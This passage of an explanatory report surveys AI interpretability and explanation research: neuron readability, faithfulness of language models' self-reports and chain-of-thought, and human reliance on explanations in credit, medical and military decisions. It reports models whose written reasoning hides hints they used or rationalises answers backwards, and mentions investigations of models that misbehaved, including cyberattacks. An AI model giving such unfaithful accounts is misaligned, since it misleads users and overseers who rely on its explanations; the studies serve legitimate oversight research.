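Autoencoders and transcoders are necessary only if the network's own neurons are unreadable. For years, a standard example of an unreadable neuron was one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

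Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these sets of activations had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

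Two further studies in 2026 found neurons more useful than researchers had expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. They traced circuits directly through neurons, which avoids the error of rebuilding the activity with a second network. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

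Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron's role. From the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

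inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with tests on 23 open models. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep active for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models therefore use a smaller fraction of their neurons while giving an investigator far more of them to read. The reply also notes that Goodfire had left one permanently active group of neurons untouched. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than the 7.8% left after switching off 92.2%.

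Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Potts spoke before Goodfire published its November measurements, which partly address his criticism. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what most parts of a model respond to and still understand very little of how those parts work together to produce an output.

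### From readable parts to a readable decision

The number of parts is the most obvious obstacle. If a model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, a loan file of 1,000 tokens involves 286 million activations. Even if only 2% were unreadable, the low end of Cammarata's estimate for a different model, nearly 6 million activations would be unreadable. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model's answer usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. An investigator might therefore recognise the concept behind every neuron in a long list without knowing which neurons determined the decision.

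Leaving out the weak activations shortens the list, but the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over a lot of text. If a lender refuses everyone with a score below 0 and an applicant scores −0.1, the omitted activations could be what led to the refusal.

Even if researchers could read a network perfectly, people would still have to choose the baseline for comparison. Every part of the two-unit network is readable, but the missing year explains the one-year applicant's low score when the applicant is compared with someone who has worked for two years, while the debt explains it when the comparison is with someone who owes less.

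### Use on deployed systems

The clearest practical use so far is in investigating language models that have misbehaved. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This behaviour has included cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators often need to know which facts in the context drove the model's decision, which is close to what a court or a military inquiry would ask.

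Researchers may not need a complete account of how a network reaches its decisions. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a way to read the concepts that a language model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model does far more automatic processing beneath these concepts, so a factor could influence a decision without appearing among them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

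There is little published evidence that anyone has used these methods to explain individual decisions by deployed medical, credit or sensor models. Many credit scores come from decision trees, which have no neurons to examine. To label a neuron, researchers must recognise what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, which is easier for passages about the *Titanic* than for radar echoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the neuron findings apply to the companies' unpublished designs, although some of the work probably carries over. The same uncertainty applies to classified military models.

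Researchers may have more success looking inside networks that classify X-rays or radar images than inside large language models. When Cammarata changed the design of an older image network called InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. Developers of medical or military classifiers could try similar changes, but InceptionV1 was built for ordinary photographs of things people already recognize, such as cats and cars.

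## Can a language model say how it weighed the facts?

A radar classifier outputs a label and a credit-scoring network outputs a number, but a language model can also write down reasons. If a bank uses one to review loan files, an officer can ask it which facts counted most. The reply is a self-report, the model's own statement of how it reached or would reach a decision. A chatbot that explains a separate network's score isn't giving a self-report, because it didn't calculate the score. Self-reports are nearly always fluent and plausible, but that doesn't show they are faithful to how the model decides.

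A language model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation with attribution graphs, which map how internal signals influence an output. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation didn't match the calculation because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

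### Asking for weights that researchers already know

To test self-reports properly, researchers need a model whose true feature weighting they know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such models by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini artificial preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every choice involved five features, and for each feature the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher score,

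Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and xᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that different features are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. A condo with the values (0.9, 0.8) scores 54 − 24 = 30, and one with (0.5, 0.1) scores 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth takes the first.

The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights behind them. Common sense was no help in guessing the weights, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

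The researchers then inferred the weights each model actually used from 50 new choices per character. These matched the intended weights well, with correlations of .84 and .87. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature, told it not to state a choice, and averaged ten such reports. The model therefore couldn't work out its weights by rereading its own choices. The reports had the following correlations with the weights the models actually used, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

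| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training on the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Same model after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in the smaller model. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest such correlation found in people is about .80.

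Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal calculations they could examine. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, by attaching small sets of extra parameters to every layer. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between their actual and intended weights. Only the largest learned to report its weights accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their actual weights, and the researchers could not explain why.

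The largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report, and nobody trained it on reports at all:

| Point in training | Choices (actual against intended weights) | Reports (reported against actual weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

A developer who checked only the model's choices at the first checkpoint would have judged it competent and would not have known that its self-reports were nearly useless.

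Between the two checkpoints, the information about preferences seems to have moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. A further experiment supports this: the 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

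The researchers also tested whether deciding and reporting used the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on for the faithful model and a matching one for the unfaithful model. They then used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of each signal's effect, to score every part of each add-on while the model was deciding and again while it was reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. This suggests that accurate reports match the decisions because the two share a cause.

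But the scores varied so much that a model with a similarity of 0.15 could easily belong to either group. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models. The method also covers only small add-ons and simple, artificial preferences.

### Retrieving a fact or observing a process

A model can accurately report how it weighed the facts without looking inward. A loan officer who explains a refusal may be remembering how they weighed the file, or may be reciting the bank's policy. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might likewise store the fact that Macbeth dislikes large condos along with the tendency to choose small ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this field, but object that the models may be retrieving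 such a stored fact instead of monitoring the process that produces the decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their experiments can't rule this out.

A report based on stored facts can still be faithful, and a bank that wants to know a model's general policy may not care where the report comes from. The source matters more when one decision departs from the usual pattern. If a model normally gives debt the most weight but refuses one applicant because of a stray phrase in the file, a report based on stored facts would still give debt as the reason.

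Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own states that outsiders lack. In an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while others have to infer it. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that language models have anything similar is mixed. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues reply that the first model could compute the answer it would give and report the relevant part without observing how it computed that answer.

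Other apparent successes have turned out to depend on clues that are also available to outside observers. Some models can estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is, but the estimate follows the style of the text rather than the actual setting. A different model that reads the same text estimates the temperature just as well.

In the most disputed experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running Claude model in 2025 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes reported a disturbance and named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

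Singh and colleagues tried the same test on open models and added a condition in which they left the internal signals unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had seemed to detect insertions often reported one here too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an insertion. They may have been responding to anything unusual, in which case their success is not evidence that they observe their own internal states. Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing experiments fail to demonstrate this ability, not that models lack it.

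### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, this text can influence the answer because the model uses it as input for the words that follow, but it can still leave out the factors that mattered most.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models then tended to pick that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever answer the model had picked.

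Anthropic tested newer models in 2025, including ones trained to reason at length. The researchers put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and looked at cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem that it couldn't work out directly, with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8, which led to 4. An attribution graph, which traces the model's internal steps, showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get the 0.8. But when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph for that problem contained the step it had written down, finding the square root of 64. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful on one problem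 and invented on the next, and Anthropic warns that invented reasoning can be very convincing.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. Any short account of a large calculation must omit something, so the reasoning may be incomplete but otherwise faithful. They tested three small models with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. By the usual standard, which counts reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful. Yet replacing such reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, which shows that the text had helped to produce the answer.

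They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra attempts made little difference. But a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a refused applicant normally receives only one explanation. If that explanation leaves out the deciding factor, it is no more useful to the applicant than a false one.

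Whether people can spot an influence on a model's answer also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models usually produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The 55.4% figure ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. A loan officer who sees only the answer would often miss an influence that the bank could have found in its records of the thinking text.

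The percentages depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models' reasoning mentioned the hint 69.7% of the time overall according to one automated judging method, and 82.6% according to another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in that paper, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, which used different questions and hints. So higher scores in newer studies are weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

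A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). It can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be less faithful for short files and quick judgements, where the model may not need to write anything to decide.

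Developers often rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and estimate that the central claims of 21.7% depend on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 treated the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether the reasoning is faithful before using it to interpret a model, but would keep it for communicating with users and for monitoring.

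### Predicting other decisions from the stated reasons

Hints are artificial, and models increasingly ignore them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary explanations instead, on the principle that a faithful one should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then has to predict the first one's judgement of another real patient, who differs in at most two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers score the explanation by

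(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores between 11% and 37%. The average score was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

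Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations consistently scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. For GPT-5 models, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the unrelated model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply without access to the first model's calculation.

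*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares stated and actual weights in a setting closer to credit scoring. The researchers varied the features of hotels, measured how much each feature affected several models' recommendations, and counted how often the models mentioned it in 35,223 stated reasons. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations from .59 to .85 and a median of about .69. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. The reasons were therefore most misleading where they fit a traveller's expectation that brand matters and list position doesn't.

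### Relying on a report about one case

A correlation of .5 or .8 describes many reports together. A simple calculation shows what it would mean for someone who has only one. Suppose the actual weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, like the random weights in the Macbeth experiment. With no report, the best guess for any weight is 0, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is about 58. A report with correlation r reduces this to

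58 × √(1 − r²)

The reader may also want to know whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. If reported and actual weights follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that they have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The last column below assumes that errors on different features are independent:

| Correlation | Typical error in a weight | Correct direction for one feature | Correct direction for all five features |
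|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 50% | 3% |
| .5 | 50 | 67% | 13% |
| .75 | 38 | 77% | 27% |
| .8 | 35 | 80% | 32% |

At .5, the report only slightly improves an estimate of a feature's weight, and it gets the direction wrong for one feature in three. At .8, it still gets one in five wrong. It is wrong equally often about which of two features had the higher weight. Many of the errors in direction will involve weights close to zero, which rarely decide a case, so the table somewhat overstates the practical harm. But an applicant who reads that a long employment history counted in their favour cannot tell whether this is one of the errors.

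Real decisions could be harder to report than the ones in these experiments. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24, while a loan officer may ask only once. Both experiments also gave each character the same weights for every choice. But in the two-unit credit network, an extra unit of debt lowered one applicant's score by 2 and another's by 5. Such a model has no single weight for debt to report, and an accurate description of its general policy could be wrong about a particular applicant.

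As with attributions, the officer can check a report by changing the file and running the model again. This takes several runs because a language model's outputs can vary. But the check won't reveal an influence that nobody thinks to test, such as the order of the documents in the file.

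## Do explanations help the person who has to decide?

A loan officer who reads an explanation may trust the software more, understand it better or make better decisions, and any one of these can happen without the others. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heatmaps high ratings for clarity and trust. A survey of opinions can't show whether the heatmaps improved diagnoses.

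A person can also understand the software without judging the case correctly. Turek's presentation on DARPA's research, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes radiologists who saw examples explaining how a program detected collapsed lungs. They predicted the program's output better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and sorts their measures into six groups. Two studies that both report a successful explanation may therefore have measured different things.

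### Appropriate reliance

People rely on advice appropriately when they accept it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as hostile, 80 of them correctly, and an officer approves or rejects each one:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles approved, out of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Other vehicles approved, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
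| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

With explanations, the officer approves 84 recommendations instead of 72, but accuracy stays at 76%. If the other vehicles carry civilians, the consequences are worse, because the officer approves 14 mistaken strikes instead of 8.

In general, if a share p of the advice is right, and the person accepts a share a of the right advice and b of the wrong advice, then

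accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here the software is right 80% of the time, so a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the acceptance of correct advice cancels out a rise of 30 points in the acceptance of wrong advice. The more accurate the software, the more easily average accuracy can hide a large increase in the acceptance of wrong advice.

Some studies can't detect this problem because they test only cases in which the advice is correct. An experiment that used only the 80 correct flags would report that explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only such cases, and lists this as a limitation.

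*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge a person's reliance on AI advice. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was a sensible policy at the time. An officer who follows a system that usually outperforms people may have relied on it sensibly even when it was wrong, which matters when someone assigns blame.

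### Experiments that added explanations

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, compared with 74.6% for people with the AI's help and 87.0% for the AI alone. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

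Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, the results were:

- People alone: 82%
- AI alone: 84%
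- People shown the recommendation and confidence: 89%
- People also shown the words that most influenced the AI: 88%

The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations produced no detectable further benefit on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

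The explanations for the logic questions were short written arguments, so they resemble advice from a language model. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. One version of the explanations showed arguments for the AI's top two answers whenever its confidence was low. Of the participants who saw this version, 63% rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. This version made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

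Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely three possible causes were. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

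| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not have made up for the damage the biased model did.

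One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Clinicians could therefore see evidence of the shortcut, but their accuracy still fell. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

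*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but the experiments varied so much that explanations could still help in some settings and harm in others.

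The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. If this explanation is right, human review will become less effective at catching errors as AI overtakes the reviewers.

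More recent medical results are similar. The 2026 imaging review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read the same 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, then rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from seeing the scans a third time.

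In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs lost more confidence after wrong predictions, and gained more after correct ones, if they also saw explanations. This result is more hopeful but uncertain, because the errors in the estimates were large.

There is less evidence on explanations written by language models. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), earlier studies mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct, not how their explanations influenced physicians.

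### DARPA's programme

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and started it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha describe two intended users in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The first is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of the software's recommendations to report or pursue. The software searches large amounts of data and often raises false alarms. The second is an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and has to know how it will behave on the next mission. DARPA wanted both users to understand their system's strengths and weaknesses, know when to trust it, and perhaps correct its mistakes.

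Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan included separate measures of users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust, and a comparison of systems with and without explanations. By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision.

Turek reports mixed results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. Letting users give the system advice, such as rules for a self-driving car, increased their trust more than explanations alone did.

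The summary also concludes that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Bansal's and Jabbour's experiments. Turek gives no effect sizes for this conclusion, so it is weaker evidence than the published comparisons from those experiments. The conclusion may hold for tasks where an explanation makes the AI's mistake obvious. DARPA's studies support using explanations for some tasks, but they did not establish that explanations generally help soldiers or analysts make better decisions.

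### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Both errors can be fatal, as can the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

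Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

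People who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after seeing its advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the switching rate is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it also includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

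Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

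Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and many cadets may have kept theirs because the AI agreed with it. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 or so expected if the count included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

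The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, and they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The public sample hardly responded to that description. This is some reason to think training could help, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. Both experiments measured the problem that explanations are supposed to solve, but neither showed participants an explanation, so neither tested whether explanations help.

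### When explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose software marks a loan application as faulty and explains that the same debt appears on pages 4 and 9. The loan officer can look at both pages and see whether it does. A heatmap over a lung shows a doctor where the network found its evidence, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

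People also weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of loan files, and each mistake the officer misses takes an hour to fix later. Checking a file saves an average of 3 minutes of later work. An officer who wants to save time will skip a ten-minute check but do a one-minute check, so an explanation that shortens the check can change whether the officer checks at all.

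Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a bonus for correct answers. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". In a targeting decision, other people suffer most of the harm from an error, so an officer's incentive to check may depend on whether anyone will later ask them to justify the decision.

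Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, likewise report that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the AI's output independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people adopted less of an AI's bias in a simulated diagnosis task when they were warned, although the diseases and the AI were fictitious.

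### From the laboratory to clinics and command posts

Laboratory experiments may underestimate automation bias. The AI in Bansal's review tasks was wrong 16% of the time, and the aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may barely check the next one.

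Bansal's participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to find out, and an analyst may never learn who was in a vehicle. Without that feedback, people have a harder time learning which explanations accompany mistakes.

Other differences could make real decisions better than the laboratory results suggest. Doctors can order another test and commanders can sometimes wait for more intelligence, but the aircraft task allowed neither. Professionals also have more at stake than participants earning a few cents per answer. But expertise alone is not reliable protection, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study were professionals working on realistic cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type.

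The experiments also test individuals, while hospitals and armed forces decide through teams and procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision rather than an operator's automation bias. A better explanation on the operator's screen would do little to prevent them.

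## What reasons does the law demand for civilian decisions?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In the European Union, data protection law and, since August 2026, the AI Act impose a similar duty. The laws differ in what people can ask for and from whom, but all depend on the decision-maker being able to find out why its software produced a given output.

### Who has to explain a credit score

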